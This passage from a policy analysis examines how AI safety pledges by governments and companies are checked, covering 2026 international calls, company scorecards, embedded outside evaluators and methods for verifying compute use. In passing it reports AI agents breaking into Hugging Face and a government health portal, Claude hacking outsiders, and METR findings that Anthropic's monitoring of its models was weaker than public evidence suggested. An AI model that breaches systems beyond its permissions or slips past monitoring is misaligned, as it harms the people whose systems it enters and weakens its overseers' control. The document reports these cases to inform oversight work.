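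It is also hard to decide when governments should have to publish. If Singapore had been obliged to publish at once, it would have announced a score 6 points too low. But a government with unlimited time for corrections could keep adjusting its test until it got the result it wanted. As a partial solution, the 2024 teams discussed having testers register their methods before they start. An assessor could then check whether a government ran the test it had registered, published the result by a fixed date and explained any later correction, without having to decide which team's score was right.

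### Promises made since September 2026

Governments have recently made several broader promises about AI safety, two of which cover testing. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models at UN headquarters on 21 September (WAM, 2026). The text, much of which is quoted by Asianet Newsable (2026), calls on companies to develop safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", and on governments to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents.

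The call's most ambitious passage urges UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross capability thresholds. Such a body might come to assess whether states keep their commitments, but a state could meet a duty to "explore" by attending one meeting. The quoted passages do not define the thresholds, and testers who disagree about scores would probably disagree about when a model had crossed one. A compute threshold would be easier to measure. Leaders and senior officials from at least 18 other countries, including Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore, endorsed the call, as did the president of the European Commission.

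Later that month Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that they agreed to set up a channel to communicate about AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November. Trump said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and did not want to share its technology.

Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that for the channel to work, each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents to report to each other, and would probably need technical staff for the work. One likely incident is an AI agent from one country breaking into computers in the other. The victim might detect the intrusion, as Australia did when an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal. Each side could therefore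 sometimes tell when the other had failed to report an incident, but an accident inside a laboratory would be much easier to hide.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November and agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions, according to the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor this. The two governments also have to decide how much human involvement is enough.

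Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) also lists four civil society groups and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI.

The Paris Call is more detailed than the others. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), the signatories will draw on the NAAIMES network to build a common framework for evaluating models. They will publish non-sensitive results in standard formats and collect them in a public repository. Developers promise to disclose known risks, let qualified outside experts evaluate their models, and set up ways to shut the models down. Governments promise to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm and plan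 to open confidential channels for whistleblowers. But Libnanews (2026) points out that the French presidency's announcement gives no timetable or penalties.

Two weeks later, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to set up a framework for managing AI risks by next year. The Brussels Times reports that he wanted independent, credible oversight to back it. States that ignore this request would not be breaking a promise. Guterres is near the end of his term, so someone else will have to pursue the deadline. The UN already has a 40-member scientific panel on AI, but its co-chairs declined to make policy recommendations because they feared politicising its evidence, so the panel seems unlikely to name states that fall behind.

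| Initiative | Deadline | Measurable duty | Monitor | Consequence of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call for Control | None reported | None for states | None yet; the proposed institution might become one | None reported |
| US–China dialogue and channel | November 2026 for the dialogue; none reported for the channel | Hold the dialogue and open the channel | Only the two governments | None reported |
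| Paris Call | None announced | Publish non-sensitive test results in a shared repository | None reported | None announced |
| Guterres's request | 2027 | Agree on a framework, if states accept the request | Independent oversight, not yet designed | None reported |

None of the four assigns an existing outside body to check states. The value of p in the compliance inequality is low because nobody has the job of looking for breaches, and M is apparently zero.

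### Are weak pledges worth having?

Supporters of weak pledges can cite the joint tests as evidence. A strict agreement in 2024 would have needed a shared testing method, which did not exist, and the institutes found many of their problems only by working together. They also learned from each exercise. After the second, they used two AI graders instead of one and hid the AI graders' verdicts from the human graders to avoid influencing them. A voluntary network could also include Kenya, which might not have joined one with strict obligations.

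Rivals may also accept no more than a modest start. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the results of the Washington summit may be close to the most that US-China relations will allow. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution told VOA that even a modest agreement could provide a foundation for later cooperation.

The case against a vague promise is that a government gets credit for it immediately and may never do the work. A minister can sign the Paris Call, announce that the country is leading on AI safety, and point to almost any test as proof. In Tingley and Tomz's experiment, foreign criticism hurt a government that had kept only part of a precise promise. When the promise is vague, critics have no figure to compare with the government's record.

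Earlier schemes partly support both sides. NATO's loosely worded spending pledge became firm only after Russia invaded Ukraine, while the EU's defence commitments stayed vague through six years of reviews. Neither case suggests that a weak pledge becomes stronger just because time passes.

A weak pledge is probably worth having if it creates a record that outsiders can check. By that standard, the Paris Call is the most promising of the four, because after a year anyone could count the results each signatory had added to the repository. The signatories would still need to set a date for the first results and agree on what counts as sensitive. Otherwise, an empty repository would not show that they had broken the pledge.

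### The missing AI powers

Tanner and colleagues cite the UN panel's estimate that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent, leaving roughly 10 per cent for everyone else. Neither country signed the Paris Call or appears among the reported endorsers of the Call for Control. The only new promises that bind them are those they made to each other, and very few details of these are public.

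Bessent attended the Paris meeting, but his government did not sign. The American companies that signed partly make up for this, since they can let outside experts test their models without waiting for a treaty. However, BetaKit notes that Google and Meta are not among them. A company also cannot promise that its government will report incidents or accept inspection.

Britain and Japan also joined the meeting but are not among the original signatories of the Paris Call. Only Canada and France, of the network's ten members, signed in their own right. The Paris Call relies on the network's work, but Britain, which coordinates the network, has not signed. It can still sign because the declaration remains open. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported closer technical cooperation but stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models.

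China is building its own organisation. On 16 July, 29 countries signed the agreement that founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, according to Xinhua's *Ethiopia commits to enhanced global AI cooperation with WAICO membership* (2026). A Chinese government research academy has also invited organisations around the world to pool their tests and resources for evaluating models. If these efforts lead to separate test standards, a model could pass in Shanghai and fail in London. Institutes from three friendly countries got different scores for the same model in 2024, so different results would not by themselves show that either side had cheated.

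## Published scorecards of AI promises

Outsiders have graded AI companies on their safety promises far more often than they have graded governments. Since 2023 companies have made pledges to the White House and at a summit in Seoul, and some have reported on how they follow a G7 code of conduct. Researchers and campaigners have compared several of these promises with what the companies did, and published the results with the companies' names.

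Companies have different reasons from states to care about a bad grade. A company can lose customers to a rival, and a government can sue or regulate it. California sued OpenAI in the same week of November 2026 that the company announced it would let in four outside assessors, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI was already under pressure because its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, that summer. It is hard to tell how much of its response was due to concern for its reputation and how much to fear of the law. A state has no regulator above it, and its citizens cannot easily switch to a competitor, so a scorecard that influences companies might not influence governments.

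### Voluntary reports under the Hiroshima code

The G7 governments drew up a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in 2023. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, opened a reporting system for it in February 2025. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* describes a questionnaire based on the code's 11 actions. Organisations explain how they assess and manage risks, report incidents and share information, and the OECD publishes their answers.

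The OECD analyses the reports as a group but does not vouch for them. It lists participants under the Hiroshima name but stresses that this is not an endorsement or certification, according to CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*. FATF also begins with a questionnaire but then sends experts to question officials, whereas the Hiroshima system relies on readers to notice if a company's answers don't match its conduct.

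The answers are also hard to compare. Observatorio Global UDLAP notes that some organisations reported on particular models while others described company-wide practices, and that some marked questions "not applicable". It adds that about half of the people working in AI had heard of the framework but did not know it well. If hardly anyone reads the answers, a company risks little by giving a misleading one.

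Participation has barely grown. Twenty organisations from ten countries tested a draft in 2024, and the first full round produced 25 reports. More than a year later, in May 2026, the number of organisations with published reports was still 25, according to CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process*. Later that month the OECD launched a second version, which OECD (2026) presents as a way to attract more participants, especially small and medium-sized companies. That could raise the total without adding any company that trains frontier models, the most capable of their time.

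Because reporting is voluntary, a company that does not report has broken no promise unless it had separately agreed to take part. The system can therefore encourage good practice and give critics something to quote, but it cannot identify most of the companies that lag behind.

### The frameworks promised in Seoul

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 placed a firmer duty on the companies that signed them. Sixteen signed at first, and others joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next AI summit, held in Paris in February 2025, explaining how it would measure severe risks and what level of risk it would consider intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below that level.

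METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, keeps a list of published frameworks. The February 2025 entry on its website names Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, G42, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, all among the first 16 signatories. These are given as examples, so at least eight companies had published frameworks. The entry does not name Mistral AI, a French company that also signed in Seoul. If Mistral missed the deadline, it was still able to sign the Paris Call in November 2026. The Seoul commitments set no penalty for failing to publish.

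Counting frameworks also does not show what companies later do with them. In July 2026, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). All four are on METR's list, so an assessor that checked only whether a framework existed would have passed them.

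### Scoring the White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored companies on their publicly disclosed behaviour, using a detailed rubric based on eight commitments. Seven companies made these commitments to the White House in July 2023, and eight more companies did so that September. They promised to make products safe before release, protect their systems and earn public trust. The study also covered Apple, which signed in 2024.

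OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent, and the average was slightly above half. Companies did especially badly on protecting model weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy a model. The average score for that commitment was 17 per cent, and 11 of the 16 companies got zero.

A company that scored zero disclosed nothing that earned a point, but it may still have protected its weights. Companies have good reason to keep some security measures secret, just as NATO members have good reason to hide gaps in their defences. But the companies had promised to earn public trust, and outsiders cannot tell whether a company that discloses nothing is keeping its measures secret or neglecting security. The scoring method at least makes each company responsible for showing that it kept its promise.

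Another difficulty is that the White House commitments covered different models depending on when a company signed. For the first seven companies, which signed in July 2023, they applied to models more powerful than the industry's frontier at the time. For the next eight, which signed in September, they applied to models more powerful than the company's own best. Suppose the industry's best model scored 100 on some test, and a company improved its own best model from 60 to 80. Only the September wording would cover the new model, so two companies that signed in different months could do the same thing and have different duties.

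### Grades in the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, has graded AI companies since 2024. Its staff collect evidence, partly by surveying the companies, and a panel of outside experts assigns the grades. FLI's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas. The table summarises its grades.

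| Area | Indicators | Highest grade | Companies with an F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | C+ | 4 |
| Current harms | 9 | B- | 2 |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | B- | 2 |
| Existential safety | 4 | D+ | 6 |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | B | 4 |
| Information sharing | 10 | B+ | 0 |

Companies did best at sharing information, which they can improve by publishing more. They did worst on existential safety, meaning their preparations for AI that could threaten humanity. This resembles the gap between rules and enforcement in ICAO's audits, but only loosely, because nobody yet knows exactly what adequate preparation for such AI would involve and the reviewers have to use their judgement.

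Anthropic had the highest overall score, 2.66, while OpenAI scored 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). The index uses an American grading scale, on which a B- starts at 2.7 and a C+ at 2.3. Anthropic got a C+ and OpenAI a C, each missing the next grade by a few hundredths of a point. Slightly more generous scoring could have changed both grades, so small changes between editions mean little.

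The 2024 edition gave Anthropic a C, gave five other companies D+ or lower, and failed Meta, according to an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. Kulp (2025) reported in *It's 'kind of jarring'* that Meta still had some of the worst possible grades on existential safety in December 2025. By July 2026 Meta had climbed from sixth place to fourth. Over the same period, the Future of Life Institute moved xAI down from fourth to seventh and gave xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral an F overall.

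Meta's rise might be a response to bad publicity, but xAI received the same kind of publicity and got worse. A company's rank also depends on what its rivals do. The index doesn't compare the companies it grades with similar ungraded ones, so it has no equivalent of the lottery that Schmidt used to study human rights reviews.

FLI is fairly independent of the companies it grades, since they cannot choose its reviewers or stop it from publishing. But they can decline to answer its survey, and they control most of the unpublished evidence. A company with a low grade can also point out that FLI campaigns for stricter limits on AI. FLI's president, Max Tegmark, said the purpose of the 2024 edition was "not to shame anybody", but a company that cares about its reputation will presumably see little difference between being shamed and having its name published next to a low grade.

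### Criticism accepted and rejected

METR obtained something close to a correction in 2026, after reviewing an Anthropic report on the risk that AI could automate AI research. It found the report's argument inadequate, then updated its review to account for changes it expected Anthropic to make. METR (2026) published both versions and explained the differences, so readers could see what it had objected to and why it had changed its view. It said it would revise its opinion again if the final public report differed in ways that mattered.

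Anthropic also withdrew a public letter to Congress, according to a list by its critic Nathan Calvin that Zvi Mowshowitz summarises in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. The letter said that incidents in which the company's model Claude hacked outsiders were best explained by misconfigured tests and were not evidence of misaligned goals. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, conceded that the letter could have been handled better. It is less clear whether public criticism caused the withdrawal.

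Critics have had less success in holding Anthropic to its older promises. In September 2023 the company divided AI risks into safety levels and promised to define level 4 by the time its models reached level 3. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with level 3 protections. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company had not defined level 4 as promised. An Anthropic spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to a revision from October 2024. The company added that its current policy contained capability thresholds for level 4. These thresholds lacked the detailed tests for warning signs that the original promise had included.

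Anthropic did not restore the promise, and in 2026 a new version of the policy also dropped the company's commitments to slow down or stop on its own if it could not provide enough assurance about risk. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz argued that this broke promises people had relied on when making important decisions. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. He may be right, because a company that stops alone could hand the lead to a less careful rival, but that is also the situation in which a promise to stop regardless of rivals is most valuable.

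The difference between these cases fits Downs and colleagues' argument about depth. Rewriting an argument or a letter costs a company little, while stopping development could cost it billions. In the compliance inequality, c was small in the cases where Anthropic gave way and very large where it did not. Anthropic has made some large sacrifices, though. Amodei says that the company held back a powerful model from general release from February to June 2026 while it improved its safeguards, and probably lost much of its lead as a result. It chose that restriction itself, so the episode is weak evidence of how it responds to being graded.

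An assessor could at least stop a company from quietly replacing one promise with another. The assessor would keep the original text, record each change, and judge conduct against both versions. Anthropic disclosed the change to its level 4 promise in a marked-up document but did not highlight it in its main version history.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Scorecards based on public evidence cannot cover most of what happens inside an AI company. In September 2026 Amodei promised to admit independent evaluators, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised them "employee-like access". Anthropic and OpenAI also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which developers agreed to work with outside auditors or evaluators. On 15 October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had started work. OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo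 Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November.

The agreements give these groups very different rights to publish. The table draws on NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* and on Apollo's terms as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Evaluator and company | Can it publish without approval? | What can the company remove? |
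|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Yes | Material in narrow categories; METR can publicly question the cuts |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | No | Anything, since publication needs approval |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Yes, except for some information from staff | Confidential material, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable |

OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication. A short delay may be reasonable if a report describes a security flaw that the company has not fixed. Without a time limit, however, a company could hold back bad news until it had released the assessed model.

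The four tests of independence used for states give mixed results here. Both companies chose their evaluators, and in many cases OpenAI also approves individual team members, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). A defence ministry that could choose its own inspectors would clearly fail one of these tests.

METR is more financially independent. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, although companies give it free use of their models. In August 2026, METR reported about $71 million in new funding commitments over six months, so neither company could bankrupt it in response to a critical report. But METR needs access to do its work, and a company that dislikes its findings could decline to invite it back.

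The main weakness is access to evidence. At Anthropic, six METR employees have company hardware, desks and roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessors, but they cannot see customer data, legally privileged papers or the design of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears leaks about its designs because the evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic may still share design details after an internal review if the stakes justify it.

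OpenAI's limits are tighter. It can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, and it chooses which staff the team may interview. If other employees approach the assessors, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that none of the assessors could read the company's internal messages and only two seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to meet staff not on the approved list, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

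Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it by other means. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. ICAO can go further and count a refusal against the state.

Whether OpenAI has kept its word depends on which promise an assessor checks. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangements plausibly satisfy the White House Accord but fall short of Altman's pledge of employee-like access. The second judgement seems right, since few employees need permission to talk to most of their colleagues. OpenAI's announcement cited the accord but not Altman's pledge.

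A company can also allow an inspection but give the inspectors too little time to understand what they find. When three outside researchers investigated the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI at first gave them two days on site, and eventually six. They had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, and they reported that the agents had much worse judgement than human researchers.

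### Findings that rest on withheld evidence

In one of METR's reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the company's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals of their own. They read an internal version of the report that contained more than the public one, so public readers could not see all the evidence the reviewers saw. They agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. They called the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment.

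Some examples withheld from the public version led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Suppose, to use invented figures, that the public evidence implies that monitoring catches 90 per cent of harmful actions, but the withheld examples suggest 70 per cent. Three times as many harmful actions would then go undetected as an outside reader would expect. METR could tell readers that the public evidence was too favourable, but readers could not check by how much.

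Anthropic had the right to veto this review or redact any part of it. It removed nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues write that no conclusion changed during the company's checks. That is reassuring about this review, but even an unused veto can influence an assessor, who may soften a passage they expect the company to reject. The arrangement announced in October removes the veto for METR's embedded team.

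METR had far more data for its second review, published in November, but the review had many more redactions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. METR also estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. It could not give more detailed estimates because of the redactions, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

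Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, admitted that the company had "redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish argued that the missing details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster, which would increase the danger. The argument is serious, but it also suits Anthropic's commercial interests. METR has the right to disclose that Anthropic made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, which helps readers judge how much they are taking on trust.

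Anthropic also had Claude review the August report before publication. Claude objected that Anthropic had fully redacted one of the most informative incidents about the models' alignment, and argued that Anthropic could have included a more abstract account. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic called the review's criticisms fair but published anyway. An outside assessor that controlled its own report could have written the abstract account itself.

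Anthropic controls the standard it is judged against as well as much of the evidence. Its *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among recent changes to its policy. There may be good technical reasons for the update, but a company that sets its own threshold could also move that threshold to avoid crossing it.

### European governments that missed a deadline

The EU's AI Act gave each of the 27 member states until 2 August 2025 to name the authorities that would enforce it and to choose one as a contact point. Several were late, including Germany, where an early election that February had interrupted lawmaking. The Act requires the European Commission to publish a list of the contact points, so outsiders can see which countries have not supplied one.

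This duty is much easier to assess than a promise to develop AI safely, because a government has either named an authority or not, and it cannot withhold the answer as a trade secret. The duty is also legally binding, so the pressure to comply need not be only reputational. The Commission can open a case against a government that misses the deadline, and the EU's Court of Justice can eventually fine it. But neither step is automatic, and such cases often take years.

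A name on the list is also little evidence of enforcement. A government could appoint an existing regulator by the deadline and give it no AI specialists, while one that missed the deadline might be hiring them. ICAO's audits address this by scoring staffing and enforcement separately.

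## Compute reporting and how it could be checked

Compute is one of the few parts of AI development that a government could report as a plain number. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. Governments could therefore agree to report to one another how many advanced chips their countries hold, where their large data centres are, and which training runs exceeded an agreed size. The usual measure of size is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations the chips perform.

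A chip count shows what a country could train, and a list of data centres shows inspectors where to look, but neither shows what the country has trained. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that the leading developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute, so a country could hold many chips and train no frontier models. Reports on training runs are the most relevant to governments' concerns but the hardest to check from outside.

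### Present duties and lapsed ones

So far these duties have fallen on companies, which answer to regulators, not to other countries. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission within two weeks, but may argue that the model does not pose such a risk. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models will have passed this threshold by the end of 2028.

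The United States had two federal rules with compute thresholds and dropped both. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 made companies report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU figure, and data centres that could perform more than 10²⁰ operations a second. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The AI Diffusion Framework, an export rule from Biden's last days in office, used 10²⁶ operations to identify "controlled models". The Commerce Department abandoned it in May 2025, just before companies had to comply. California's AI safety law, SB 53, still uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

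An agreement between governments would have to require each government to pass on the figures and let others check them, which none of these rules does.

### Estimating the size of a training run

Suppose a developer trains one model on 20,000 chips for 100 days. Each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so assume that they achieve 40 per cent of their top speed, a share known as utilisation. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so the total is

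20,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 7 × 10²⁵ operations

That is seven times the EU threshold. Under the old American order, the developer would not have had to report either the run or the data centre, whose capacity of 2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second is a fifth of the order's threshold.

An outside assessor would rarely know these inputs exactly. The table shows the effect of a chip count that could be wrong by a quarter either way and utilisation between 30 and 50 per cent.

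| Chips | Utilisation | Operations in 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 30% | 3.9 × 10²⁵ |
| 20,000 | 40% | 6.9 × 10²⁵ |
| 25,000 | 50% | 1.1 × 10²⁶ |

The highest estimate is almost three times the lowest. If the state reported 8 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the EU threshold, the assessor could safely call the report false, because even the lowest estimate is nearly five times as large. It could not say the same of a report of 5 × 10²⁵, which lies inside the range. It also could not call a report of 9.5 × 10²⁵ false under an agreement with a limit of 10²⁶, even though its best guess is lower and the true figure might be over the limit. The utilisation assumptions are part of the assessor's method, so it should publish them before any reports arrive.

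All this assumes that the chips were all used for a single model, which is often the hardest thing to prove. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites an estimate that OpenAI had about 500,000 chips at the start of 2025, and another that 44 per cent of its compute went on running models for users. Counting the chips would therefore give only an upper limit on how much training OpenAI did.

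Chip counts are therefore more useful for ruling out a breach than for proving one. A site with 500 of these chips could not reach 10²⁵ operations in 100 days even if every chip ran at full speed in an 8-bit format, which roughly doubles the rate. An inspector who was sure of the count could rule out a breach there without seeing any code.

Good estimates of real training runs have sometimes depended on leaks. According to leaked data that Transformer describes, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 older A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An A100 is about a third as fast as an H100, so at 30 to 50 per cent utilisation the run would have taken between 1.9 and 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. Most of that range comes from uncertainty about utilisation, and all of it lies above the EU threshold. Without the leak, the range would have been much wider.

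Outside estimates can also be consistently too high or too low. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and that public estimates had typically been too high. An assessor that relied on those estimates might have accused a truthful company of under-reporting. The assessor would need evidence from inside the data centre, or at least a reliable count of the chips, to call a report false.

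### What each kind of check can show

Researchers have worked out in some detail how states could get such evidence. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification that could each provide separate evidence of compliance. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates how soon governments could use various methods against a well-resourced state that wanted to cheat. The table combines the two papers' assessments. The last column is partly inference, because the secrets at risk depend on how inspectors do the work.

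| Check | What it can show | Readiness | Secrets at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip records | How many chips a country should have | Possible now for new chips, harder for those already sold | Suppliers, customers and size of stockpiles |
| Satellite images and energy data | That a large site exists, and roughly how much power it uses | Available now, but only as supporting evidence | Few from images; working patterns from detailed meter readings |
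| Inspections | How many chips are on site and whether they stay there | Possible now, if the state allows access | Hardware and layout, and code if inspectors ask for it |
| Devices in or attached to chips | Where a chip is, or what it is computing | Mostly needs years of development | Few if the devices are secure; models and data if they are not |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Hidden sites, false reports and banned projects | Available now | Anything the staff know |

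Scher and Thiergart would track chips rather than search for secret data centres. Developers are getting better at spreading one training run across several sites, so a search for one very large building could miss the run, but nearly all advanced chips pass through a short supply chain. A register that starts with new production would omit the chips already sold, and a small fraction of those could be enough to train a dangerous model.

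Satellite images can show that a data centre is being built, but not what its computers are doing. Baker and colleagues treat them as a supplement to their six layers. Energy data is also ambiguous. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 20,000 of them need about 14 megawatts before cooling, and many ordinary data centres use that much. Training models and serving customers produce different patterns of power use, but Scher and Thiergart think a state could probably disguise them.

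Inspection needs the least new technology. Inspectors could visit declared sites, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. They could also limit how much data flows between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips with a slow outside connection can answer users' questions, because text takes up little space, but it cannot contribute efficiently to a large training run. Inspectors could check the cables without reading any code, so the developer's secrets would be fairly safe. The obstacle is political, because a government would have to let foreigners into some of its most valuable buildings.

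Devices could reduce the need for visits. A chip could prove roughly where it is by answering signals from servers in known places, because a fast reply means the chip must be nearby. It would sign each reply with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could fake the location. Other devices would sit outside the chips and record the data passing between them, or measure their power use. Verifiers could then rerun a sample of the declared work and see whether the results matched. To do that without exposing a company's model, they would need a data centre that both sides trusted.

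Opinions differ on how far off this is. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one kind of attached device in under two years and fit it to existing chips. In the Oxford study *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues conclude that states could verify rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, even on pessimistic assumptions. They are much less hopeful about AI in weapons and other mobile devices. Baker and colleagues expect states to be able to get around the technical layers until researchers solve a long list of problems. These views are compatible because the Oxford estimate depends on an effort that governments had not begun when the study appeared.

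Whistleblowers need no new hardware, and they can report things that no sensor would detect, such as an order to falsify a register. Their value depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. A frontier training run involves many engineers, which makes a report more likely, but a government that punishes informants may deter all of them from coming forward.

### Accounting for all the chip time

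An assessor could combine these methods in what Scher and Thiergart call "compute accounting". The data centre keeps a log of everything its chips do, verifiers check samples of the log, and the operator has to show that any unexplained chip time is too little for a forbidden training run.

The 20,000 chips in the example provide 2 million chip-days in 100 days. At full speed, 10²⁵ operations take about 116,000 chip-days, or 5.8 per cent of the total. The verifiers would therefore have to account for more than 94 per cent of the chip time to rule out a hidden run of that size.

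Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, suggest that AI companies log every workload and publish how much of their compute they use for research that makes models more capable. They accept that their basic method would not work against companies determined to mislead, but argue that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6 per cent. That is close to the best accuracy anyone has proposed.

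An error of that size matters more for larger companies. If 6 per cent of the chip time at a company with 500,000 chips stayed unexplained for 100 days, that time would be enough for about 10²⁶ operations at 40 per cent utilisation. The same percentage could almost rule out a frontier training run at a small site but leave room for one at OpenAI. An agreement should therefore set the permitted gap as a number of operations, because a limit set as a share of each country's compute would be most lenient towards the United States and China.

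### Finding and deciding in a draft treaty

Most proposals for checking compute don't specify who would act on the results. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) do so in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which contains the full text of a possible treaty. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which believes that AI far smarter than people would probably cause human extinction, so the limits they propose are strict.

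States would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the EU's reporting threshold. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, a state would have to submit the code, the data and an estimate of the operations in advance. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. States would register these groups within 120 days and update the register at least every 90 days.

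The limit on chips supports the limit on training. Sixteen H100s would take two years at full speed to perform 10²⁴ operations, and about five years at 40 per cent utilisation. Anyone who wanted to break the training limit in a reasonable time would need a cluster that also broke the chip limit.

A technical body would collect the reports and coordinate inspections. An executive council, initially made up of the United States and China, would oversee it. The council would appoint the technical body's head, set its budget and decide whether a state had broken the agreement. It would act by consensus, and each member could veto the technical body's decisions. The table compares this arrangement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites and whose board was a model for the council.

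| Question | Draft agreement | IAEA |
|---|---|---|
| Who gathers the evidence? | The technical body, and American and Chinese intelligence | The agency's inspectors |
| Who makes the finding? | The executive council, by consensus | A board of 35 governments, by vote |
| Who decides what follows? | The council, or any member acting alone | The UN Security Council, or governments acting alone |
| Can the accused state block the finding? | Yes, if it is the United States or China | No |

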